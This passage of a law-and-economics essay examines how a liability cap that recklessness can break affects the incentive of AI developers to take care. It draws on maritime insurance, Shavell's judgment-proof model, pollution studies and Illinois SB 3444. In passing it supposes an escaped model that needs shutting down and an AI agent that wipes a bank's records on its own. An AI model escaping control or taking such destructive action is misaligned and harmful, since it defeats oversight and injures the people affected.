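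Clubs often pay anyway. Claimants can have a ship arrested, and the club will usually give them a written guarantee to get it released. A club that regularly left claimants unpaid would also make its members less welcome in port. But this doesn't help claimants much when the ship has sunk and the owner has no other ships. IMO's guidelines on shipowners' insurance allow the clubs' position, since the recommended insurance has to pay only if the owner has met every condition in the policy.

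The oil-pollution conventions change this. They require tankers to carry insurance, and victims can sue the insurer directly. In a direct claim the insurer cannot use a pay-to-be-paid clause or plead that the owner is bankrupt. It can still refuse if the owner's own wilful misconduct caused the pollution, and it keeps the benefit of the cap even when the owner has lost it. (The *Prestige*'s insurer has relied on its pay-to-be-paid clause against Spain, which sought far more than that cap.)

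Suppose the $400 million of harm in the example came from an oil spill, with the same cap. If a court broke the owner's cap without finding wilful misconduct, the victims could collect $50 million from the insurer and pursue the owner for the rest. If the owner could pay only its $30 million, they would receive $80 million in total. If the insurer proved wilful misconduct, they would again receive only the $30 million, plus anything from the international funds that top up compensation for oil spills.

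A direct claim also depends on there being an insurer able to pay it. IOPC Funds (2025), the bodies that run those international funds, report that more ships have been sailing with inadequate insurance or none. Williams stresses that national and local authorities rely heavily on certificates of insurance when they let ships trade. He also notes that the certificates recognise the insurer's right to refuse a claim because of the owner's misconduct.

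### Punishing the owner

Defenders of this arrangement can reply that the insured fund is supposed to compensate victims. The owner loses the cap and the insurance together for a different purpose, which is to make it pay personally for something close to deliberate harm. Few people would defend a policy that covered such harm, because the owner could then sink its ship or knowingly endanger other people's property at the insurer's expense, a clear case of moral hazard.

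The argument is a reason to make the owner pay, but not a reason for the victims to lose the insurer's $50 million. The Croatian case note criticizes *Peracomo* on this ground, because the loss of cover left the cable's owners dependent on what they could collect from the man who had cut it. Williams finds it ironic that the man's conduct was not serious enough to remove his cap but was serious enough to deprive an innocent claimant of the insurance. The owner's assets also limit the punishment.

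Other kinds of insurance separate the two questions. Under British compulsory motor insurance, an insurer may have to compensate someone whom a driver injured deliberately, then recover the money from the driver. A law on capped liability could similarly make the insurer pay victims up to the cap whatever the policyholder had done, while the policyholder owed everything above it. If the insurer could claim its money back only after the victims had collected, the victims in the example would receive $80 million, and the owner would still lose everything it had.

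The insurer could still treat $50 million as its maximum payment. It would have to charge somewhat more, because it would sometimes pay claims for wilful misconduct and recover nothing from an insolvent owner. In shipping that cost is probably small, because such conduct is rarely proved.

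## How a breakable cap changes a developer's incentive to take care

The limit on what a company can pay also weakens its incentive to take care before any accident, because damages give it no reason to prevent losses it will not have to pay for.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the standard account of this effect. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000. In a larger example, an electricity company with $100 million of assets could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm. Because the company can lose only $100 million, it may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on running it safely.

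In the model from the first section, a firm that can pay for all the harm h chooses the spending on care x that minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm whose assets y are smaller than the harm minimizes x + p(x)y instead. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above some level of assets, care rises with assets.

Negligence gives a firm that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability the same care only makes it less likely to owe something. In Shavell's model, such a firm can therefore still take the best level of care under negligence. But if its assets are too small, ignoring the standard costs it less than meeting it.

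The same problem discourages firms from buying insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise have to pay. Shavell concludes that such people may sensibly buy too little insurance or none.

### Adding a breakable cap

Let H be the harm, A the assets that victims can reach, C the cap and q the chance that victims prove the conduct test. Suppose the firm has no insurance and is liable for any disaster it causes. If a disaster happens, the firm can expect to pay

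(1 − q) × min(C, A, H) + q × min(A, H)

where "min" means the smallest of the amounts in brackets. The first part covers the cases in which the cap holds, and the second those in which it breaks.

Suppose a developer much larger than the one in earlier sections has $200 billion of reachable assets and could cause a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The law caps its liability at $10 billion, but victims would have a 1 per cent chance of breaking the cap. After a disaster, the developer has a 99 per cent chance of paying $10 billion and a 1 per cent chance of paying $200 billion, so its expected payment is $11.9 billion.

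Now suppose a precaution would cut the chance of this disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would reduce expected harm by $5 billion. The developer's expected payments would fall by $1 billion without a cap, but by only $59.5 million with one. If the precaution costs $500 million, only the uncapped developer buys it. The capped developer would buy it only if victims had at least about a 47 per cent chance of breaking the cap. If the precaution costs $2 billion, neither developer buys it, although it would leave society $3 billion better off.

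The cap's effect depends on the size of the disaster. The next table shows what the same precaution is worth when the harm is smaller or larger.

| Harm | Reduction in expected harm | Uncapped developer saves | Capped developer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $250 million | $52 million |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $59.5 million |
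| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $59.5 million |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | $1 billion | $59.5 million |

The cap makes no difference to a $5 billion accident. For accidents that cause between $10 billion and $200 billion in harm, it weakens an incentive to take care that would otherwise have been right. Above $200 billion, the developer has too little incentive even without a cap, so removing the cap would solve only part of the problem.

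As long as courts rarely break the cap, its size matters more than the conduct test. Doubling the cap to $20 billion would add $9.9 billion to what the developer expects to pay after a disaster, while doubling the victims' chance of breaking it, from 1 to 2 per cent, would add only $1.9 billion. A legislature could make the developer buy the $500 million precaution either by raising the cap to about $99 billion and keeping the current test, or by keeping the $10 billion cap and adopting a test that victims could meet almost half the time.

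In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are unlikely to be held liable, two problems that economists had often treated as one. A breakable cap can involve both. Lawmakers can sometimes make up for a low chance of liability by increasing damages, but higher damages add no deterrence for a developer that would already lose everything if held liable.

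Some precautions, such as a reliable way to shut down an escaped model, limit the damage from a disaster instead of making one less likely. If a shutdown system halved the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion, the developer would save nothing, with or without a $10 billion cap, because the harm would still exceed both the cap and the developer's assets. To encourage such precautions, economists have suggested making firms pay less than the full harm, according to the literature review in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003). If the developer owed a fifth of the harm instead of a fixed amount, halving the harm would save it $100 billion after a disaster.

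### When care affects the chance of losing the cap

So far we have treated the victims' chance of breaking the cap as fixed, but it should be higher against a careless developer. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent if the developer skips the $500 million precaution and zero if it buys the precaution. Skipping it leaves a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the developer $105 billion on average, so its expected liability is $1.05 billion. Buying it leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of paying $10 billion, an expected liability of $50 million. The precaution therefore reduces the developer's expected liability by $1 billion, as much as it would with no cap.

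A further precaution might cost $300 million and cut the chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent, reducing expected harm by $2.5 billion. An uncapped developer would buy it because it would save $500 million in expected liability. The capped developer no longer risks losing its cap, so it would save only $25 million and would not buy the precaution. The conduct test therefore gives the developer a strong reason to take enough care to avoid recklessness, but little reason to take more.

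Even that sharp incentive depends on what the developer expects courts to do. The developer takes the first precaution only if it thinks that skipping it would give victims at least a 24 per cent chance of breaking the cap. The English shipping cases give the developer little reason to expect a chance that high, since no claimant in them has broken the 1976 cap by proving recklessness.

A developer can't know exactly what a court will call reckless, so it may take more care than this to leave a margin. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster, reducing the victims' chance of breaking the cap by ten percentage points is worth $190 million to the developer. But once its conduct is clearly not reckless, taking more care gives it no further protection against losing the cap.

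A test that depends on knowledge can also discourage developers from investigating risks. Under Article 4, a developer can protect its cap by making its models safer, or by making sure that nobody senior learns how dangerous they are. Suppose a safety evaluation might reveal a problem that would take a year to fix. A developer that would fix the problem has no reason to avoid the evaluation, but one that would release the model anyway has a good reason to skip it, because the results would be evidence of what its executives knew.

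#### How demanding the standard should be

Recklessness is a much lower standard than reasonable care. *Realistic Standards* (Ganuza and Gómez, 2008) shows that lowering a standard can make a firm with few assets more careful. Such a firm compares the cost of meeting the standard with the cost of ignoring it and risking what it owns. If the standard is too demanding, the firm ignores it and takes only as much care as its assets justify. The best standard to set for such a firm is therefore the strictest one it will still choose to meet.

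The 2003 working paper includes an example in which each halving of the risk costs the same amount. If that example is applied to the $1 trillion disaster, with costs measured in billions of dollars, each halving costs about $690 million. The best level of care costs $6.9 billion and reduces the chance of disaster to 0.1 per cent. An uncapped developer with $200 billion would ignore a negligence standard set at that level, because it could spend $5.3 billion on care and accept a 0.5 per cent chance of losing everything, for a total expected cost of $6.3 billion. If the standard instead required a risk of 0.19 per cent, meeting it would cost slightly less than $6.3 billion, so the developer would comply and the risk would fall by more than half. In this example, a firm will meet the best standard only if its assets are at least 37 per cent of the harm.

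This is a good argument for making a conduct test less demanding than ideal care, and also for enforcing it reliably. Suppose the developer keeps its $10 billion cap if it meets the standard, and otherwise has some chance of losing it. For given costs of care, the strictest standard the developer will meet depends heavily on how likely it is to lose the cap if it falls short.

| Chance of losing the cap after a breach | Strictest standard the developer will meet |
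|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.19 per cent risk of disaster |
| 50 per cent | 0.36 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 5.2 per cent |

The exact figures depend on the invented cost of care, but they show how far Article 4 is from a standard of this kind. Article 4 removes the cap only if someone knows that the loss will probably happen, which suggests a risk above 50 per cent, more than 250 times the risk in the table's first row. Ganuza and Gómez's result supports lowering a standard until firms will meet it, but Article 4 is far below the level that a developer with $200 billion would meet.

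Ganuza and Gomez's rule sets a higher standard of care for firms with more assets, so a firm could get a more lenient standard by moving its risky work into a poorly funded subsidiary. They accept that the rule fails when firms can do this. *Soft Negligence Standards and the Strategic Choice of Firm Size*, a later paper by Ganuza and Gomez (2011), finds that when firms choose how many assets to hold, lower standards encourage them to stay larger. A lenient standard that applied equally to every developer might therefore avoid the problem, although it would require too little care from the richest ones.

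### The case for a breakable cap

Supporters of a breakable cap can argue that it makes the risk insurable, and that insurance guarantees victims some compensation. They can add that the cap stops liability from deterring useful work, while the conduct test leaves the worst offenders liable for the full loss. Each of these claims is partly right.

Shavell's model gives some support to the claim about insurance. After a $1 trillion disaster, a $10 billion policy would be worth nothing to the owners of a developer with uncapped liability, because they would lose the company anyway. With a $10 billion cap, the same policy would pay the developer's whole debt unless the cap broke, so the developer has much more reason to buy it. But insurers can already limit what they pay by writing a limit into the policy, without a statute. Lawmakers could also require a developer to carry insurance while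 leaving it liable for everything above the policy limit. And insurance would cover only a small part of the worst harms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning in the prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Even if payment were certain, a $10 billion fund would pay victims of the $1 trillion disaster only one cent on the dollar, while an uncapped developer with $200 billion could pay them 20 cents. Ignoring delay and legal costs, victims would do better with the uncapped claim if they had more than a 5 per cent chance of winning it and collecting. But Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take several years, or even decades, to reach a final judgment, so a fund that paid within months could be worth a good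 deal to people who had lost their homes. A cap alone would not make that payment certain. The law would also have to make the developer strictly liable and stop the insurer from refusing to pay.

The worry that liability will deter useful work is harder to dismiss. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 per cent chance of the $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The release is worthwhile only if its total benefits exceed $10 billion. A developer with uncapped liability expects to pay $2 billion and will release the model if it expects to earn more than that. It will make the right decision if it keeps a fifth of the benefits and the rest go to its customers and other people. If it keeps less, liability will sometimes stop a worthwhile release.

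The capped developer expects to pay only $119 million, so it makes the right decision only if it keeps about 1.2 per cent of the benefits. If it keeps between 1.2 and 20 per cent, full liability deters it too much and capped liability too little. Above 20 per cent, even full liability deters it too little, and the cap makes this worse. Nobody can know in advance what share of a new AI model's benefits its developer will keep, so the argument can support some cap without supporting one as low as $10 billion.

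The wide spread of a model's benefits also bears on whether to release it, but doesn't excuse releasing it carelessly. A $500 million precaution that prevents $5 billion of expected harm is worth taking however widely the benefits are spread. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, which already removes much of the threat to useful work. Supporters of a cap can fairly reply that courts make mistakes, especially when they judge an unfamiliar technology after a disaster, and that a cap keeps such mistakes from ruining careful developers. Judges also sometimes limit "enormous" liability on their own initiative, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, so developers might have an unpredictable cap even without a statutory one.

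The final premise, that the worst conduct brings full exposure, is true of what the developer owes but not of what it pays. If the cap breaks, the developer owes $1 trillion but pays only $200 billion. The threat is even weaker for a developer that is running out of money, because it has little left to lose and may gamble on a hasty release. And if victims can seldom prove that the developer's conduct met the test for breaking the cap, even a rich developer can discount the threat heavily. An easier conduct test would make the premise much stronger.

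### How much a developer could pay

The $200 billion in the example is close to what one leading developer may now have. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company sold nearly all the shares in the initial offering, so most of the money went into the business rather than to earlier investors. Anthropic (2026) reports a final total of 1.127 billion shares and a private sale at the same time. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after costs.

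Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway, among companies other than banks, held more cash at the end of June. The proceeds of the sale bring Anthropic's total to roughly $248 billion, minus whatever it has spent since.

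Its market value is much higher, but victims could not collect it. The share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and a disaster could destroy those expectations within hours. The price was unstable even without a disaster. Anthropic's value passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading before the shares closed at $97.17, according to AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). That closing price implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. The next day the shares fell to around $83 before recovering to $88.91.

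After a disaster, a developer could no longer count on selling new shares to pay its victims, and it might have little else to sell. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that AI startups' assets are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and brands, and often lose much of their value when a company fails. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so a startup's most valuable staff can leave for a competitor.

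The cash could disappear too. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. If the company failed, its suppliers could claim for broken contracts alongside the victims. Suppose it had $250 billion left and owed $1 trillion to victims and $250 billion to suppliers. If they were paid in proportion to their claims, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get $200 billion. Much less than $250 billion might remain by the time a court gave judgment.

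Trout argues that inability to pay is not the main problem with the largest developers' incentives. He takes $20 billion as roughly the most insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay that amount. In mid-2025, Trout thought many startups probably could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised several times that amount in its share sale alone.

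This is convincing for a $20 billion accident. But Trout chose the figure because insurers might be able to cover it, and it is not an estimate of how much harm AI could cause. A developer that can easily pay $20 billion is still judgment-proof against a $1 trillion disaster. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.)

A low cap also weakens deterrence more now that developers are richer. A $10 billion cap does not reduce what a developer with $5 billion could lose, because it could never have paid more than $5 billion. For a developer with $200 billion, the same cap removes 95 per cent of what it could otherwise lose in damages. A legislature that set a cap when developers were poor would have to raise it as they grew richer, or the cap would weaken their incentive to take care more each year.

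### Other reasons to be careful

Shareholders can lose a developer's market value in a disaster, even though victims can't collect it. Suppose the disaster would wipe out $1.5 trillion of market value. Halving a 1 per cent chance of that loss is worth $7.5 billion to them, more than the $5 billion reduction in expected harm. They should want the developer to buy even the $2 billion precaution, with or without a cap. If managers think this way, the cap may hardly affect how careful they are.

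Trout makes a similar criticism of the judgment-proof model, which assumes that a firm cares only about its current assets and ignores future profits and anything other than money. Trout asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI, would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and guesses that they would not. That guess is only an intuition, and Trout also cites studies of environmental accidents that found strong evidence that firms take less care when they can't pay.

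Future profits can also make a developer less careful. Trout describes a race for market share in which a company that stops to test its models may fall behind. Suppose winning is worth $1.5 trillion and a delay for testing reduces the developer's chance of winning by one percentage point. The delay costs the developer an expected $15 billion, twice what its shareholders gain from the lower risk of disaster. High market value therefore encourages cheap, quick precautions more than slow ones.

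A company's reputation depends partly on its competitors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors about a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, even one its own models did not cause (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). If one developer's disaster would damage them all, a careful developer could lose much of its value through another's mistake, while the careless one would bear only part of the damage it did to the industry. Trout compares this with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and sees it as a reason individual developers may do too little to protect their shared reputation.

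Some developers also have duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of its directors. These arrangements could lead Anthropic to buy precautions that cost more than they save it, but its directors still decide how much safety is worth. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

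Criminal law can punish executives personally, and a liability cap does not protect them from prosecution. Shavell points out that the fear of prison might restrain people who would not take enough care if only their assets were at stake, although criminal penalties are expensive for society to impose.

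## How firms have behaved when they could not pay for the harm they caused

Much of the evidence on whether firms take less care when they can't pay comes from pollution, which happens often and which regulators record. Economists have studied what firms did when a law made it harder to escape paying, and when a court ruling made it easier.

### Oil and gas producers in Texas

Texas requires companies to seal oil and gas wells they no longer use, because an open well can contaminate groundwater. A company with no money can go out of business instead and leave the well to the state. In June 2001 the legislature passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, a financial guarantee that the state can draw on if the operator does not pay. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this change to measure how firms behave once bankruptcy protects them less.

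Most of the operators were tiny. Before the law took effect, 60 per cent earned less than about $250,000 a year and 20 per cent earned less than $27,000. Boomhower roughly estimates that one abandoned well does $120,000 of damage, mainly by putting groundwater at risk. The damage from a single well could therefore exceed what at least 40 per cent of operators earned in a year.

Each operator had to post its bond when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose when the rule applied to them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had bonds with the output of firms that didn't yet have them. His *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports the results for all 10,489 operators in the study.

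| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Operators leaving the industry that year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 per cent |
| Output of the smallest 80 per cent of firms | Down about 5 per cent |
| Wells abandoned by departing firms, per lease | Down 65 per cent |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 22 to 24 per cent |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) | Down 69 per cent, or 51 per cent when compared with Louisiana |

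Small firms accounted for most of the change. Among the smallest fifth, the share leaving the industry rose from 16.5 per cent in 2001 to 28.3 per cent in 2002, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers broke the water rules noticeably less often after the law passed, while large drillers' record did not change. Many of the operators with the worst records left, and larger, more careful firms took over most of their production.

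The evidence on exits is strong because so many small firms left in the one year when the bonds became compulsory. The evidence on accidents is weaker. Half the blowout records did not clearly identify the operator, so Boomhower compared statewide totals before and after the law. The smaller fall relative to Louisiana suggests something else may have reduced blowouts too, although the other rules Texas changed at the time were mostly procedural. A bond also both puts more money at stake and brings in an insurer that charges careless firms more or refuses to cover them, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

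### When parent companies gained more protection

Unlike the Texas law, the US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it easier for some firms to avoid paying. The case concerned the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, more than many subsidiaries can afford.

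Before the ruling, federal appeal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Some made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others made it pay only if it had abused the legal separation between the two companies, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court held that a parent is liable only if it abused that separation or ran the polluting plant itself. This gave parents more protection where courts had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere.

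Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They estimate that plants whose parents gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic chemicals into the ground than the control group. These plants also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to equipment and production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra pollution apparently came from weaker prevention. The effects were largest where the subsidiary was close to insolvency, as the judgment-proof model predicts. Plants with no parent company did not pollute more, so a regional economic trend is a less likely explanation.

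The pollution estimate is fragile, however. Nearly 85 per cent of the records show no ground pollution. Akey and Appel analysed logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one pound to every figure. An increase from zero to nine pounds then counted about as much as one from 1,000 to 10,000. A Poisson regression, which can handle zeros without this adjustment, gives a 5 per cent fall in pollution for the simplest version of their comparison, with a margin of error from a 27 per cent fall to a 25 per cent rise.

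The finding about prevention avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a plant changed its production processes. But plants reported such changes in only about 5 per cent of records, so a drop of 15 to 17 per cent amounts to less than one percentage point.

Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the date of the oral arguments, shares in the parent companies with the most to gain rose by about 0.8 to 1.5 per cent more than those of other parents. There was no similar rise around the decision itself. Akey and Appel suggest that investors had already guessed the outcome from the judges' questions, which is plausible for a unanimous ruling. But testing two dates gave the study two chances of finding an effect.

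A parent company could normally lose no more than it had invested in its subsidiary. *Bestfoods* narrowed the conduct that would remove this limit, which resembles changing the exception to a liability cap. But the old and new tests both concerned the parent's role in running the subsidiary or its plant, and a court could apply them without deciding whether anyone had been reckless.

### Moving dangerous work to smaller firms

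A rich company can also hand its dangerous work to a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of Kepone, a pesticide, to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two of its former employees. Kepone dust soon covered the factory floor, and emissions from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid (Alberini and Austin 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*).

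Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the US economy. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which can take many years to make people ill. By the time workers can sue, a small employer may have closed or paid out its profits. Using data on small firms entering each industry between 1967 and 1980, they found that many entered the industries with the highest potential liability after the law became stricter. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, also found that firms facing such claims were less likely to keep every stage of production in-house.

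This pattern fits the theory, but a count of new firms doesn't show why they entered. Small firms might have had lower costs, or smaller workplaces might have faced lighter safety rules. The figures also don't show whether more workers fell ill as a result.

Alberini and Austin looked directly at injuries from chemical spills. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of American states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, and once Alberini and Austin allowed for this, the policy appeared to reduce injuries. Without that adjustment, strict-liability states had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states that required proof of negligence. Because the adjustment reverses the result, the finding depends heavily on how well the researchers modelled the states' decisions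 to adopt strict liability.

They also found that in strict-liability states, a 1 per cent increase in the number of small factories was associated with 1.24 per cent more injuries, while the number of large factories made no difference. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of large factories instead. Large companies may have passed risky work to small ones to avoid strict liability, but statewide totals can't show that any particular company did so. The abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* makes a weaker claim than Ringleb and Wiggins did, suggesting that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes but that there were not necessarily more of them.

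*Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, NBER, 2026) follows hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from one owner to the next between 1992 and 2023. In its data, about 8 per cent of wells changed hands in a typical year. Wells with little left to produce were sold more often, usually to a smaller company. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than idle wells that had not been sold.

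Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A small company with low costs can profitably run a poor well that a large one would have given up on, and wells sold to small firms did stay in production more often. That doesn't explain why the new owners left so many idle wells unsealed, but the wells that companies chose to sell may have been harder or more expensive to seal in the first place.

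### Single-ship companies

Shipowners can get a similar result without selling anything by putting each ship in its own company. Suppose a family owns ten ships worth $40 million each, with no debts. One ship sinks and causes a $400 million loss that insurance does not cover, and a court breaks the cap. If one company owned the whole fleet, the victims could claim the nine remaining ships, worth $360 million. If each ship had its own company, they could claim only against the company that owned the sunken ship, which would have no other assets.

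The family would lose the ship in either case. With separate companies, uncapped damages would add almost nothing to that loss, so the threat of them gives the family little further reason to be careful. Insurance on the ship itself may pay out, but the money may go to the owner's banks, as most of it did after the *Atlantik Confidence* sank.

Owning each ship through a separate company matters much less in an ordinary accident, because the P&I club usually pays. It matters most when the harm exceeds the insurance or the owner's misconduct has ended the cover, which is also when breaking the liability cap ought to have its greatest effect. Separate companies also have legitimate uses, such as letting a bank lend against one ship without worrying about the debts of the others. If single-ship companies had more accidents than large fleets, researchers would still have to check whether they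 also owned older ships or sailed more dangerous routes.

### Tanker spills after 1990

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 was passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil into Alaskan waters. It imposed strict liability, with a cap that was fairly easy to break. Price (1991), in *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, described the dilemma for tanker owners, who faced much greater liability under the Act and still had to comply with state liability laws. Some people feared that responsible owners would stop serving American ports and leave the trade to owners of "rustbuckets".

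That does not seem to have happened. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *Decline listed for spills off the US*, the analyst Golob called the Act the likely main reason that major tanker spills had become smaller and less frequent. Golob said that owners, operators and charterers had all tried harder to prevent them. This judgement was informed, but it was not based on a comparison with similar ships that the Act did not cover.

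The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reports that no spill of more than 1 million gallons occurred in US waters from 1991 to 1995, the only such period in Coast Guard records going back to 1973. Before 1991 there had been 18 such spills over roughly two decades, or about one a year. At that rate, the chance of five years without one would have been less than 1 per cent, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation unless the rate had already been falling. But a few large spills dominate the figures, and one or two more could have changed them substantially.

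The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, which reduce the amount of oil that escapes after an accident, but double hulls probably explain little of the early improvement. According to the National Academies, double-hulled ships made up 4 per cent of the world tanker fleet in 1990 and 10 per cent in 1994. Even if a double hull prevented every spill, that increase would have reduced spills by only about 6 per cent, assuming that the ships visiting the United States were typical. Double hulls later became much more common, so they could explain more of the later improvement.

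Other causes are harder to rule out. Coast Guard hull inspections reduced the size of spills during loading or unloading. Tanker spills also became much less common worldwide (GlobalSpec, *Oil spills are less common than ever. Why?*), including where the Act did not apply. Shipping companies may have improved their training and navigation everywhere after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, regardless of the Act.

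Comparing the same ships' spills in American and foreign waters could help separate these causes. A ship has the same hull everywhere, but liability under the Act applies only to spills in the United States. If a ship's spills declined more in American waters than elsewhere after 1990, its hull could not explain the difference, though stricter American inspections might. The comparison would still miss some of the Act's effect if American liability led owners to train their crews better and those crews sailed more safely everywhere.

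The Act introduced its conduct test together with strict liability and the hull rules, so the test's effect can't be identified from the spill record. None of the other studies isolates the effect of a recklessness exception. The Texas law changed how much money was available to cover the operators' liabilities, and the state clean-up laws changed whether anyone had to prove fault.

### From polluters to AI developers

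The relevant measure of a firm's size is its assets relative to the harm it could cause. A developer with $200 billion could pay for a fifth of a $1 trillion disaster, and a driller with $24,000 could pay for a fifth of the damage from a typical abandoned well. So although frontier developers are far larger than the Texas drillers, such a developer resembles the smallest drillers, who reacted most to the bonds. Large drillers hardly reacted, but they could probably have paid to seal their wells anyway.

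Drillers differ from AI developers in other ways. A tiny driller has little to lose when it closes, while a developer's shareholders could lose more than $1 trillion. Drillers also know from experience that wells eventually run dry and need sealing, so the cost is close to certain. The executives of an AI company might believe that a catastrophe will never happen, in which case the size of their liability would hardly affect their decisions.

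Large companies sometimes use subsidiaries to isolate their risks. Akey and Appel found an effect of about 17 per cent among plants with publicly traded parents, roughly three times that in the full sample, although this estimate depends on the same treatment of zeros. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes similar behaviour among the 67 largest American chemical groups. A large company's response may also depend on who controls it. Gormley and Matsa (2010) found in *Growing Out of Trouble?* that corporate responses to liability risk were related to how much of the company managers and institutions owned.

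A frontier developer would find it harder than Allied Chemical did to hand its most dangerous work to a company worth $32, because training a leading model takes billions of dollars and scarce staff. But it could still train the model itself and let a poorly funded subsidiary or customer run the riskiest applications. A law could discourage this by holding the developer liable for harm its model causes, whoever is running it.

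The effects of a liability cap on AI catastrophes would also be much harder to measure. Boomhower had records of thousands of violations and abandoned wells. If five AI developers each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be one about every 20 years on average, or every 40 years under a law that halved the risk. It could take generations to tell from the disasters alone whether the law had worked. Researchers would have to study more frequent events, such as security breaches, or what developers spend on testing. Even then, they would need to know whether fewer breaches or more spending also made a catastrophe less likely.

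## Would a frontier developer's conduct break the cap?

There are too few catastrophes to study, so one way to judge a conduct test is to apply it to decisions a developer might make. American legislators have drafted two bills that would protect AI developers from liability unless they were reckless, and the wording of those bills can be tested this way.

### The Illinois bill

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it. The bill covers anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10^26 computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

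It protects developers from claims for "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. It is enough that the model "materially enabled" the harm, even if it did not cause it.

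The bill would therefore protect the developer if terrorists made a nerve agent with the model's help, or if an AI agent wiped a bank's records on its own. It would probably not protect the developer if a hacker personally directed the model to wipe the same records. Ordinary tort law would apply to that attack, however large the loss.

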